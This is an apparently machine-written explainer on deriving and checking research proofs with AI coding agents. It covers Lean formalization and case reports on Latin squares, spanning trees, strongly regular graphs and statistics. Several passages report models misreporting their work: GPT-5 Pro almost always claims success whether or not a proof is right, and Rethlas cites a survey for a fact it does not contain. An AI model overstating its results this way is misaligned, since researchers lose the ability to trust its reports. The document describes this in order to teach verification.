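# Deriving a research proof with an AI coding agent, and checking it before relying on it

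## What a proof must establish, and how a coding agent produces one

A mathematical proof derives a statement from stated assumptions and known results. Researchers in mathematics, statistics and computer science now ask AI coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write proofs that the researchers intend to publish or build on. A coding agent is a language model run in a program that lets it read and write files, run code and work for many steps on its own. The agent returns a document that looks like part of a paper. Many such documents are correct, but some contain errors that the model, other models and human readers all missed, so the researcher has to check the proof before relying on it.

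### Theorem, lemma, gap

A Latin square of order n is an n × n grid of n symbols in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, like a sudoku without the boxes. *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (Bean, 2026) proves that if fewer than n²/4 cells (rounded down) are filled, the number of ways to complete the grid is even. Codex and Claude generated much of the argument under Bean's direction.

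A statement with a proof is a theorem, and the condition after the "if" is its hypothesis. For a 3 × 3 grid the threshold is 2, so the theorem covers a grid with one filled cell. A single 0 in the top left corner leaves four completions, an even number. Adding a 1 in the bottom right corner brings the number of filled cells to 2, so the hypothesis fails, and only one completion is left. Because 1 is odd, the theorem also implies that a grid with fewer filled cells than the threshold can never determine a Latin square uniquely.

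A lemma is a smaller statement proved on the way to a theorem. Bean gives each placement of a symbol in a column a tag, such as x or y, multiplies the tags of placements made together, and adds up the alternatives. Only whether a count is even matters, so Bean cancels identical products in pairs. Bean also discards any product that contains the same tag twice, because it would put one symbol twice in a column. The lemma is that, under these rules, the square of any expression with no constant term is zero. For example, the square of x + y is x² + y² + 2xy. The first two terms are discarded because each repeats a tag, and the two copies of xy cancel. The same happens with longer expressions. This argument is an informal proof, which means it is written in ordinary mathematical prose for a reader to judge.

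The words "no constant term" matter, because (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x² reduces to 1. Near the end of the main proof, Bean shows that every product of entries from a certain table must use some entry twice. By the lemma, every such product is zero, but only if no entry of the table has a constant term. That condition is far from obvious, because Bean had earlier added 1 to several entries of the original table and then removed the 1s by row and column operations. Bean proves that the condition holds. A text that went straight from "some entry occurs twice" to "the product is zero" would have a gap, meaning a step that the text asserts but does not justify. The step is true here, but in another proof the same jump could hide a false step, and a reader could not tell from the wording.

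In a formal proof, the author writes the definitions, the statement and each step in a computer language, and a program called a proof assistant checks them. Lean is one such program, and its kernel is the small part that accepts or rejects steps. The kernel would reject any use of Bean's lemma on a table entry without a proof that the entry has no constant term. The idea of a formal proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that form. *Epistemic Value of Proof* discusses what philosophers call the Standard View, which holds that a published informal proof is a sketch or abbreviation of a formal one. On this view, a reader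 who accepts the informal proof trusts that someone could fill in the missing steps.

### Three questions about any proof

Anyone who means to rely on a proof has to ask whether the statement is the one they need, whether the argument establishes it, and whether they understand why it is true. A good answer to one of these questions may not settle the others.

A correct proof can establish a different claim from the one intended, which is called a statement mismatch. Bean's paper shows how easily this can happen. Its second theorem gives the smallest number of clues that determines a Latin square, taken over all squares of order n. For one particular square, that number is only a lower bound, as Bean points out. Formal checking does not rule out mismatches. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), OpenAI released 722 AI-written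 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that their paper claimed.

Most people mean the second question when they talk about checking a proof, and a machine can answer it almost completely. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years, is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted it, and Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works.

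How much the third question matters depends on how the proof will be used. A researcher can cite a result without understanding its proof, but needs that understanding to weaken a hypothesis or adapt the argument to a neighbouring problem. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a case involving matroids, combinatorial objects that abstract the notion of linear independence. Liu's group asked an agent called Rethlas whether a certain polynomial attached to a matroid always has only real roots. Rethlas produced a counterexample in just under five hours. Two human authors then worked out the general method behind it and used that method to refute a second, related conjecture. Rethlas had done what the prompt asked without identifying the connection. The mathematician Pavel Etingof is concerned with the same shortfall when he compares an AI-generated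 proof to "a revelation beamed on us from an alien civilization". In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), he makes whoever publishes such a proof responsible for turning it into understanding.

### What happens in a session

A language model continues a text roughly one word at a time. It runs inside a program often called a harness. As Shurui Liu explains, when the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run a script or search the literature, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model can draw only on its context, which is the text it is currently given, so anything it will need later has to be saved in a file.

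Claude Code and Codex run on the researcher's own computer. Robert Lipshitz, a managing editor of *Geometry & Topology*, explains in *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* (2026) that the researcher starts a session by opening a terminal in the folder that holds the paper and typing "claude". By default, the agent may read everything in that folder, but it asks permission before it edits a file, runs a shell command or searches the web. The harness enforces these limits, so the model cannot choose to ignore them.

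The researcher begins by stating the problem. In the first prompt, on 11 October 2026, Bean asked Codex to prove the conjectured formula and pointed it to a folder with five background papers. Bean also gave fallback goals, such as proving a special case or making any improvement on the best known bound. The prompt opened with the command "/goal", which keeps the agent working until it reaches the goal. Other researchers put standing instructions in a file. For the experiments in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), the agent expanded short human prompts into a detailed instruction file, with guidelines such as taking notes and making backups. Shurui Liu advises asking the agent to "prove or disprove" a statement that might be false.

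The agent next reads the supplied papers and searches for others, and what it finds can change the statement it tries to prove. In Bean's case, the goal shifted from the original conjecture to a stronger claim about even numbers of completions, which Bean had posed at a conference years before.

Alongside the reading, the agent writes and runs small programs to look for counterexamples. Claude counted completions for every partial Latin square of orders 3, 4 and 5 with one fewer filled cell than the threshold, and ran random tests at orders 6 and 7. An odd count anywhere would have refuted the theorem. Such searches also test the lemmas. Tianle Liu (2026), in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, reports dropping several overly strong intermediate claims after Codex found counterexamples to them. The agent can pass heavy computation to a separate program. *ProofCouncil*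 (2026) describes an agent that can hand one focused task per round to a Codex worker, with a soft limit of an hour. It also keeps research notes on lemmas, checks and dead ends so that later rounds don't repeat them.

On larger jobs, the main agent starts subagents, each with its own context and a bounded piece of the problem. Tianle Liu used them for subproblems and for hostile audits of the argument. In one run that Shurui Liu describes, Claude Code directed seven Codex workers for about five days. They accumulated 3,157 small results that had passed a verifier (a model or agent asked to accept or reject a proof), and the final theorem needed 499 of them.

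The draft then has to be reviewed by a person or a model. Many workflows give it to an agent with a fresh context, which sees the proof but not the reasoning that led to it. Shurui Liu's reason for this is that models, like human authors, tend to believe their own proofs. A stricter variant uses a model from a competing company as the reviewer. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), Codex reviewed Claude's results blind and Claude reviewed Codex's, with a random one-in-ten chance of an additional independent audit. Codex also did four full audits of the paper, three of which found errors that the systems then corrected and checked again.

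Revision can change the proof itself as well as its wording. Bean's first complete argument relied on an outside theorem from algebra. When Bean asked for a version without it, Claude found the elementary step with the added 1s, which replaced the theorem. Codex and Claude then rewrote the exposition, adding small worked examples at Bean's request. The session took three days and ended, as most do, with a LaTeX file, the standard source format for mathematical papers. Shurui Liu estimates that a problem the user expects to be solvable takes 30 minutes to three hours with Codex or Claude Code.

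### Why a well-written proof is weak evidence

Before language models, a long and technically competent text was some evidence that its argument was right. Its writer had to know the definitions and the literature and had usually worked through most of the steps, and people who could do that were often right. A language model can produce the customary phrases of a proof whether or not the step behind them holds. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that AI arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. Clear writing is therefore no longer much reason to trust a proof, though muddled writing is still a reason to doubt it.

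Tianle Liu's manuscript runs to more than eighty pages on how quickly a sequence of random rotations becomes thoroughly mixed, with named lemmas, a map of the argument and an audit of what depends on what. Liu and Codex produced it in about three days, plus one day of repairs. The abstract warns that a line-by-line human check of several derivations is unfinished and calls the paper a preliminary report. Without that warning, little in the prose would have shown readers that the checking was incomplete.

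Trust in a known colleague rests on other things, such as their record in the field, the reputation they could lose, and usually their ability to say which step worried them most. Some of this shows in the writing. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Tao (2025) observed that the strategies people try and the failures they learn from shape how they present a proof, including the order of the argument and the choice of notation. He contrasted this with machine-generated proofs.

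A coding agent's track record is also a less reliable guide to its next proof. The same prompt can give different results on different runs, and the results also depend on the setup around the model. Shurui Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups. Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, proved the result in 44 minutes, but for one fact it needed, its proof cited a theorem in a survey that did not contain that fact.

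### What the systems can do, and one mathematician's doubts

As of December 2026, AI systems prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November. On December 2, Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. It constructs an operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself apart from the two trivial ones. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and checked it with three kernels. It separately confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces, a broader class for which counterexamples already existed. Public models do comparable work. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song, 2026),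 written with Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, solved a long-open problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in December that the three credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Lipshitz, by contrast, reported around July 30, 2026 that he had not found Claude useful for proving theorems or discovering new mathematics, and that its ability to mislead in that work was potentially harmful. He would not trust it to prove anything nontrivial correctly, and he compared the mathematical intuition of even the strongest current models to that of "an okay graduate student". He does recommend Claude for editing and programming, and says that when he argued with it about a sign in a formula, it usually turned out to be right.

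Lipshitz based his report mostly on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5.0 and Opus 4.8. Bean used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later, so the timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Lipshitz had noted rapid improvement over the previous six months. Selection explains some of the rest. OpenAI's 722 papers came from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to Shurui Liu, and about half of the papers were unverified when the company released them.

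## Case reports: derivations that held up after checking

Bean's account of the Latin square theorem is a case report, in which a researcher describes how one proof came about and what the AI contributed. Five other case reports cover algorithms, graph theory, statistics, probability and convex analysis. In the three from 2025, experts questioned a chatbot and corrected its answers, while in the two from 2026, AI systems supplied most of the mathematics.

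### Minimum spanning trees in linear time

Suppose a company wants to connect its offices by cable and knows the price of every possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. For decades nobody knew whether an algorithm could always find one in linear time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed multiple of m, the number of possible links. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published an algorithm that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. The best proven bound without random choices was Bernard Chazelle's, from 2000. It is m times the inverse Ackermann function, which grows without limit but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build.

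Song, Khanna and Putterman removed that factor in a report of November 23, 2026. The main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers described these ideas as "entirely generated by AI", "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

Running such an algorithm can test only part of the theorem. Anyone can run it and an older method on the same random networks and compare the total weights of the two trees. Trust in the linear bound has to come from the proof, because timing the runs would not confirm it. Chazelle's extra factor would be at most 4 in every run, so an algorithm with that factor would look linear too.

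The bound also answers an older question. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is as fast, up to a constant factor, as any algorithm that uses the prices only by comparing them, but they could not determine its running time. Since the open problem concerned algorithms of this kind, theirs must also run in linear time.

### A graph with 266 vertices that cannot exist

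A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. It is strongly regular with parameters (v, k, λ, μ) if it has v vertices, every vertex has k neighbours, any two joined vertices share λ neighbours, and any two unjoined vertices share μ. For example, the Petersen graph has parameters (10, 3, 0, 1).

*Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266, 45, 0, 9)* (Akiyama, 2026) proves that no such graph exists. Simple counting rules out many sets of parameters, but not this one. Each of the 266 vertices would have 45 neighbours, each with 44 further neighbours, which makes 1,980 edges leading to the other 220 vertices. Each of those 220 would share nine neighbours with the first vertex, and 220 × 9 is also 1,980. Earlier results had excluded the graph only under extra assumptions, for example that it contains 56 vertices with no edges among them.

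Akiyama, who calls the project "human-directed and LLM-led", chose the problem, set the objective and gave continuing instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did the initial mathematical research. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, wrote the first Lean version. GPT-6 Astra later shortened the argument and wrote the current exposition. Akiyama credits the models by stage of the work and does not vouch for which model found which lemma.

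The proof in an earlier, unpublished draft ruled out the remaining possibilities with certificates, which are data files showing that a finite system of conditions has no solution. A program can confirm a certificate, but a reader learns little from it about why the graph is impossible. GPT-6 Astra replaced the large certificates with an argument that a person can follow.

That argument supposes that the graph exists and fixes one vertex. It turns the 220 vertices not joined to it into vectors in a 12-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points. It then uses these vectors to build a 24-dimensional lattice of a very restricted type and eliminates the possible shapes one after another. In the last surviving case, three whole numbers x, y and z record the lengths of two projected vectors and the angle between them. They would have to satisfy

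4x + 4y − 2z = 50,

where x and y each come from the list 0, 4, 6, 12, z² is at most xy, and z is a multiple of 3 whenever x and y are both 6.

A reader can finish the proof by hand from here, using z = 2x + 2y − 25. If x is 4 and y is 12, then z is 7, and its square, 49, just exceeds 48. If x is 4 and y is 6, then z is −5, and its square, 25, just exceeds 24. Of the ten possible pairs, only x = y = 6 meets the condition on z², but it gives z = −1, which is not a multiple of 3, so the graph does not exist.

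The contradiction depends on the list of allowed values. An earlier step in the same lemma rules out the value 10 because it would force another vector to be shorter than its lattice allows. If that step were wrong, x = 4, y = 10 and z = 3 would satisfy every remaining condition, and there would be no contradiction. Someone who checked only the final arithmetic would miss the error.

Akiyama's whole proof is formalized in Lean, and the kernel accepted it using only Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement uses the definition of a strongly regular graph from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, which reduces the risk of a statement mismatch. A script searches the source for unfinished proofs and confirms that the main file draws on all 258 modules of the project. A second checker, nanoda, accepted the 77,402 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Repeating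 the Lean build takes just under 15 minutes on a desktop computer, and the nanoda check takes another 24 seconds. These checks do not cover the paper's prose, as Akiyama points out, so a reader who learns the argument from it still has to read it critically.

Human proofs in the same area have failed too. Bhaskar Bagchi published an argument in 1988 that would have excluded one of the structures in Akiyama's proof, and a correction in 1991. Andries Brouwer found an error in the argument's linear algebra.

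### A minimax rate in robust statistics

The 2025 reports describe work with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in a chat window. The most detailed is *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* by Dobriban (2025), a statistician who had been stuck on the problem for more than two years.

A probability density describes how thickly data are spread around each point. The task is to estimate the density at one chosen point from n observations after something has shifted them all by a small amount, on average at most ε. The minimax risk is the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. Dobriban wanted its rate, meaning how it depends on n and ε when constant factors are ignored. The answer is the larger of two terms,

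n^(−2s/(2s+p)) and ε^(2s/(s+1+p/r)).

Here s measures how smooth the density is, p is the number of dimensions, and r determines how the shifts are averaged (with r = 2, ε limits the root mean square shift). The first term is the classical rate without contamination, and the second is the error added by the shifts.

For one dimension, s = 1 and r = 2, Chao and Dobriban showed in 2023, without AI, that the error added by the shifts lies between ε^(4/3) and ε^(2/3). The correct rate is ε^(4/5). For ε = 0.01, the old bounds are about 0.002 and 0.046, and the true rate is about 0.025. Dobriban had not known which of the two bounds needed improving, and both did.

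The upper bound comes from a standard estimator that counts observations in a window of width h around the chosen point. Smoothing over the window causes an error of about h^s, which shrinks as the window narrows. The shifts cause a second error by moving observations into and out of the window, and this error grows as the window narrows. The 2023 proof bounded the second error by a multiple of ε/h², in effect treating every observation as if it were where the estimator is most sensitive. GPT-5 Pro suggested following each observation along a straight line from its original position to its shifted one and averaging the estimator's sensitivity along that line. Most observations are never near the window, so for one dimension and r = 2 the bound improves to a multiple of ε/h^(3/2). Setting this equal to h^s gives h = ε^(1/(s+3/2)), and squaring the error h^s gives the second term of the theorem.

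For the lower bound, which shows that no method can do better, the model suggested the dynamic Benamou–Brenier formulation, which Dobriban had not known. It bounds the distance between two densities by the transport cost of any continuous flow that turns one into the other.

Both ideas were right, but the model had left out much of the justification. The averaging argument requires an optimal transport map from the original density to the shifted one, and the density must stay bounded along the straight lines. For both facts, GPT-5 Pro cited a textbook by Filippo Santambrogio whose results cover only Euclidean distance, while the theorem allows other distances. After further searching, Dobriban found the map in a 1996 paper by Wilfrid Gangbo and Robert McCann. Boundedness was the hardest part. The model found no suitable reference for it and could prove it only after Dobriban provided a sketch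 of the proof. Filling in such details sometimes took days.

One of the printed extracts from the chat contains a smaller error. It shows an early version of the lemma for the lower bound, in which a small bump changes a density that is at least c wherever the bump is located. The bound in the extract has the factor 2c, but the argument gives 2/c. The bound has to grow as c shrinks, because mass must move farther to produce the same change where the density is low. For the uniform density on an interval of length 1, c equals 1 and the two factors agree, so a test on the simplest example would not have caught the error. The final lemma has the correct factor.

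Dobriban checked the answers by reading them closely and telling the model about each mistake. The model almost always claimed success, whether or not its proof was right, and it tended to answer a reported mistake with a longer and more complicated repair. The work took a few weeks and hundreds of queries, with up to 25 minutes of computation for each answer. Dobriban estimates it could have taken several months without AI. Dobriban also asked the model to review the manuscript, and it found small inconsistencies, such as using both p and d for the dimension. These findings were useful because a person can confirm them at a glance.

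### A rate of convergence to the normal distribution

In *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025) chose a subject they knew very well, the Malliavin–Stein method, which Nourdin introduced with Giovanni Peccati. The method measures how close a random quantity is to a normal distribution. For certain quantities Z built from Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and variance 1, the distribution approaches normal exactly when the average of Z⁴ approaches 3, its value for the normal distribution. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had proved this for a sum Z = X + Y of two such quantities, one of odd and one of even order, without saying how fast the distribution becomes normal.

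The team asked GPT-5 for a rate of convergence. The resulting theorem bounds the total variation distance between the distribution of Z and the normal distribution by √(6κ), where κ is the average of Z⁴ minus 3. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If κ is 0.0006, no event's probability differs from its value under the normal distribution by more than 0.06.

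GPT-5's first answer took about three minutes. The statement was broadly correct and the tools were suitable, but the formula for the covariance of X² and Y² was wrong. When the researchers asked the model to check the formula, it gave a wrong explanation and kept the error. It corrected the formula only after they quoted the exact identity they doubted and asked why it should hold.

The identity concerned products of functions after symmetrisation, which means averaging over the order of the variables. In the simplest case, u and v are functions of one variable each, and their symmetrised product is half of u(x)v(y) + v(x)u(y). Twice its squared length is ‖u‖²‖v‖² plus the square of the inner product of u and v. GPT-5 omitted the inner-product term. Diez and colleagues write that the error could have invalidated the whole proof. The inequality still holds because the proof needs only a lower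 bound on the covariance, and the missing terms are never negative.

In a new session, the researchers asked for a version with Poisson noise, which arises from counting random events. GPT-5 immediately identified two terms that vanish in the Gaussian case but may not vanish here. It missed that the covariance of X² and Y² is still never negative, although this follows from a formula in a paper they had given it. When they asked whether that paper contained anything like this, it answered no. After they named equation (2.4), it immediately derived the fact and restated the theorem. It also produced a counterexample showing that the theorem can fail without its extra assumptions.

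After all these corrections, the paper of September 2025 still contains a slip in the main proof. Here κ = A + 6B, where A is the combined contribution of X and Y taken separately and B is the covariance. The printed steps bound a certain variance by A + 12B, which is at most 2κ. The paper has 3κ/2 instead, and the 6 in the theorem depends on it. With 2κ, the 6 would become an 8. The theorem is still true, because the cross term between X and Y is uncorrelated with the other two terms. This brings the variance down to at most 2κ/3, a tighter bound than the theorem needs. In the Poisson counterexample, two of the listed averages are three times too large (6 and 12 instead of 2 and 4), but the formula that follows uses the correct values.

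Three experts looking for mistakes found a conceptual error in the model's first answer, but arithmetic errors still reached the paper. Either the model or the authors may have introduced them. These errors don't matter to a researcher who only wants to know that the distribution becomes normal, but anyone who wants to use the constant 6 in a calculation would need the repaired argument.

Diez and colleagues compare working with the model to supervising a junior assistant. They expected the model to save time, but the work took longer because they had to verify everything it produced and keep steering it.

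### A lemma in convex analysis

A function of one variable is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If a function is not convex, a string pulled tight underneath its graph runs straight from one dip to the next and traces the largest convex function that lies below the original. Mathematicians call this function the biconjugate, and the idea carries over to any number of variables.

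*Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (Salim, 2025) adds a small multiple t of a smooth bump h to a strictly convex function φ. The sum φ + th may not be convex, so its biconjugate may differ from it. Salim needed the biconjugate's gradient at a point x for research on optimal transport. For almost every x, once t is small enough, the biconjugate equals φ + th at x and has the same gradient there, ∇φ(x) + t∇h(x), with no error term. Salim had not found this result in the literature but does not claim with certainty that it is new.

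When Salim asked GPT-5 Pro directly for a proof, it mostly gave wrong ones. It correctly showed that φ curves upward at x, but then concluded that φ curves upward by at least a fixed amount throughout some neighbourhood of x. That does not follow, because the assumptions don't guarantee that the curvature varies continuously. When Salim objected, the model proposed a weaker claim, that the biconjugate agrees with φ + th at x, though perhaps not at nearby points. Salim calls this the key conjecture.

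Salim then suggested proving it by showing that φ + th lies above its tangent at x everywhere. GPT-5 Pro proved this inside a small ball around x. It also identified that the result should extend outside the ball, but its attempts repeatedly used the inequality −‖y − x‖ > −r for points y outside a ball of radius r. Those points are farther than r from x, so the correct inequality is −‖y − x‖ < −r.

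Salim completed this part alone. On the surface of the ball, φ lies on or above a certain plane, and at the centre it lies below that plane. If φ were also below the plane at some point outside the ball, convexity would keep it below the plane along the whole line segment from the centre to that point, including where the segment crosses the surface, which is a contradiction. The bump is then too small to push the function below its tangent. The model supplied the last step, from touching at x to having the same slope at x, correctly on the first attempt.

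In the published proof, Salim printed the model's main ideas in blue and added the chat as an appendix, with comments on some of the mistakes. Wilfrid Gangbo, who had proved a related lemma in 1994, reviewed the main proof. Salim concludes that GPT-5 Pro significantly sped up the research, although it never produced a fully correct proof.

### What case reports cannot show

None of the five reports gives a success rate, because people rarely write up failed attempts at a proof. Dobriban mentions several claims that the model had trouble proving and says that at some point the only choice was to give up. If the attempt to prove the main theorem had also failed, there would probably have been no report. A few authors say how many problems they tried. Salim cites an experiment by Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi in which GPT-5 Pro solved three of five open questions in combinatorial optimisation,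 but five questions are too few for a reliable rate.

Many papers give less detail about the AI's part than these five. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on using many machines to find a spanning tree of nearly minimum weight, discloses that the researchers developed the ideas behind Theorems 1.1 and 1.2 with ChatGPT-6 Astra. Such a disclosure shows where the AI contributed, but not how many wrong versions came first or who found the errors.

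Diez and colleagues picked a question that they describe as not particularly difficult. Nobody had tried it, and the tools already existed in the field. Salim wanted a problem simple enough to discuss with a model. Success on such questions is weak evidence of how the same models would have done on harder ones. The 2026 cases show that later models can solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but they do not show how often.

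The people who checked the 2025 proofs were also unusually qualified to do so. Nourdin had helped create the method GPT-5 was using. Dobriban had about 15 years of research experience and considers such expertise indispensable for using AI in advanced mathematics. Both could recognize a confident but wrong answer that a newcomer might have accepted. Akiyama's result depends less on the reader's skill because anyone can rerun the Lean check, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

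The reports also don't show whether AI saves time. Dobriban estimated that it saved up to several months, while Diez and colleagues thought it saved them none. Neither team solved the same problem again without the model, so both estimates are based on the researchers' own sense of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

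## Paired case studies in statistics: where the same models succeed and fail

Case reports mostly describe proofs that worked out, but in *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026) also report failures. They took eight proof problems, most from their own ongoing projects, and arranged them in four pairs. Each pair comes from one area of statistics and contains one problem where AI gave useful help and one where it did not. They tried GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and saw the same pattern in all three, so most of their examples come from GPT-5.4.

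They argue that statistical proofs differ from most proofs in pure mathematics. A statistician first has to turn a scientific question into a model, and a correct proof under the wrong assumptions is useless. The proof itself usually adapts a known technique, so much of the skill is in choosing the right one. The result should also be sharp, meaning close enough to the truth to show what the error depends on.

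### Fixed and random effects

The first pair comes from genetics. Linkage disequilibrium score regression (LDSC) estimates how much of the variation in a trait, such as height, is heritable. It compares the strength of each genetic variant's association with the trait to the variant's LD score, a measure of its correlation with other variants. Sun and colleagues asked for the exact variance of this estimator when the LD scores are known.

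The variants' effects on the trait were meant to be fixed, unknown numbers. Most of the LDSC literature treats them as random draws, and the model did the same even when the prompt specified fixed effects. Suppose a measurement equals an effect plus noise of variance 1/n, where n is the sample size. If the effect is fixed, the measurement has variance 1/n. If the effect is itself a random draw with variance 1, the total variance is 1 + 1/n, which stays above 1 however large the sample. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, so a reader who checked only the algebra would not notice that the model's result was about random effects instead of fixed ones.

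The prompt that worked included the sentence "Do NOT assume that they are random effects". The model then produced a five-term formula that matched one two of the researchers had published, but derived it differently. The formula is right. One can confirm this by writing each person's genetic data as a multiple of the trait value plus an independent normal remainder. Given the trait values, the estimator is then a quadratic function of a normal vector, and the moments of a chi-squared distribution give all five terms.

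The harder problem was to show that the full estimator, which also estimates the LD scores, is approximately normal in large samples. Sun and colleagues named a paper with a suitable variance calculation and a theorem by Sourav Chatterjee for the final step. All three models failed. Gemini gave only a sketch. GPT-5.4 assumed the variance of the estimated LD scores, which it should have derived from the statistical model. Claude proved normality around a different target, which it had defined using the estimated LD scores, so a confidence interval based on its theorem would be for that target instead of the original one.

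### A copula limit, and a strategy the experts rejected

A copula describes how two variables depend on each other after each has been rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. C(a, b) is the probability that the first is at most a and the second at most b. To study how often both are extremely small, Sun and colleagues define

κ = limit of log C(γu^δ, u^(2−δ)/γ) / log u as u shrinks to 0.

Here δ, between 0 and 2, sets the direction of approach to the corner (0, 0), and γ is a positive scale factor. The task was to prove that κ does not depend on γ. For independent variables, C(a, b) = ab, so γ cancels and κ is 2.

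With the bare prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a long derivation that used an unusual technique and left out conditions its steps needed. Sun and colleagues' first hint was to show that the expressions for any two values of γ eventually differ by less than any chosen ε. Their second was to do this by adding and subtracting intermediate terms and applying the triangle inequality, |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|. The model then split the difference into three parts, bounded each by ε/3 and stated conditions on how the limits converge. Sun and colleagues judged this proof correct and rigorous.

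For the failure in this pair, they kept the problem and replaced the hints with four keywords, such as "tail dependence". The model proposed to trap the expression between two others, using the fact that a copula never decreases when either argument grows. Sun and colleagues rejected this as the wrong strategy, but it works. Take δ = 1 and compare γ = 4 with γ = 1:

C(u/4, u/4) ≤ C(4u, u/4) ≤ C(4u, 4u).

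The two outer terms belong to γ = 1, with u/4 and 4u in place of u. This changes log u only by the constant log 4, which becomes negligible relative to log u as u shrinks. So when we take logarithms and divide by log u, both outer terms have the same limit, and the middle term must share it. The same argument works for other values of γ and δ, with other constants in place of 4 and 1/4.

This proof assumes only that the limit exists for one value of γ, and it shows that the limit then exists for all the others. The triangle-inequality proof adds conditions on convergence, so its theorem is weaker. Sun and colleagues also report unverified assumptions and loose steps in the model's written proof. If they are right, the model chose a better strategy than the experts did but carried it out poorly.

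### A risk bound that is valid but uninformative

Transfer learning uses data from one site, such as a hospital, to improve predictions at another, the target site. In the third pair, Sun and colleagues asked for the sharpest possible upper bound on the prediction error when the number of features grows with the number of observations and the target site does not record every feature.

The model's first answer split the error into sensible parts. It then replaced a covariance matrix with its largest eigenvalue times the identity matrix, which treats every direction in the data as if it varied as much as the most variable one. If one of 100 uncorrelated features has variance 50 and the other 99 each have variance 0.5, the variances add up to 99.5, but the replacement gives 5,000. The inequality holds, but the bound is about fifty times too large. For other terms, the model assumed limits that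 random matrix theory can calculate. The resulting bound did not show how the error depends on the sample size or on the similarity between the sites.

Sun and colleagues then named two papers without reproducing their arguments, one with exact limits for ridge regression and one with a way to split the risk of this type of estimator. The model now kept the exact expressions where they existed and used an inequality only for the error of the source site's estimate, where none was available. A reader who checked only whether each step follows would have accepted the loose bound too, because recognising that it was too loose required knowing what a good answer looks like.

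In the harder version, each of several source sites fits a ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero by an amount that depends on a penalty λ. A second stage combines the coefficients, and a third adapts them to the target site. Even with a third paper to draw on, the model assumed that the error covariance of each local regression converges to some matrix V, and that of the combined estimate to another matrix, C. It derived neither matrix, though both appear in its final bound.

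A simple case shows what V hides. If the features at a site are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, the expected squared error of a ridge coefficient is

(λ²a + σ²/n) / (1 + λ)²,

where a is the average squared size of the true coefficients, σ² is the noise variance and n is the sample size. This formula shows how more data helps, and it gives the best penalty, λ = σ²/(na). The task asked for the best penalties, but nobody can work them out from an unspecified V. The assumption is also unclear in itself. The number of features grows with the sample, so the covariance matrix keeps getting larger and has no fixed matrix to converge to.

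### Privacy curves

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published results. Let P and Q be the distributions of the published result for two datasets that differ in one person's record. The more alike P and Q are, the less anyone can learn about that person. Researchers describe this similarity with three curves. The first gives the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between P and Q, for each order α. The second gives, for each ε, the smallest δ such that P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ for every event S. The third gives the error rates of the best test for telling P from Q. Sun and colleagues asked whether each curve determines the others when the noise is symmetric around zero.

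The model's first answer was that the (ε, δ) curve contains less information than the other two. That is true for arbitrary P and Q, because the curve compares them in only one direction. But with symmetric noise, reflecting the results about the midpoint between the two noise-free values swaps P and Q, so one direction determines the other. The model corrected its answer after a one-sentence reminder about the symmetry.

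The equivalence that Sun and colleagues report still lacks a condition. Suppose the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and the noise-free values are a distance d apart, with d less than 2. Some results are then possible under P but impossible under Q, so the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order, whatever d is. But δ equals d/2 for every ε, so the Rényi curve does not determine the (ε, δ) curve. Requiring the Rényi divergences to be finite, for example, would exclude this case.

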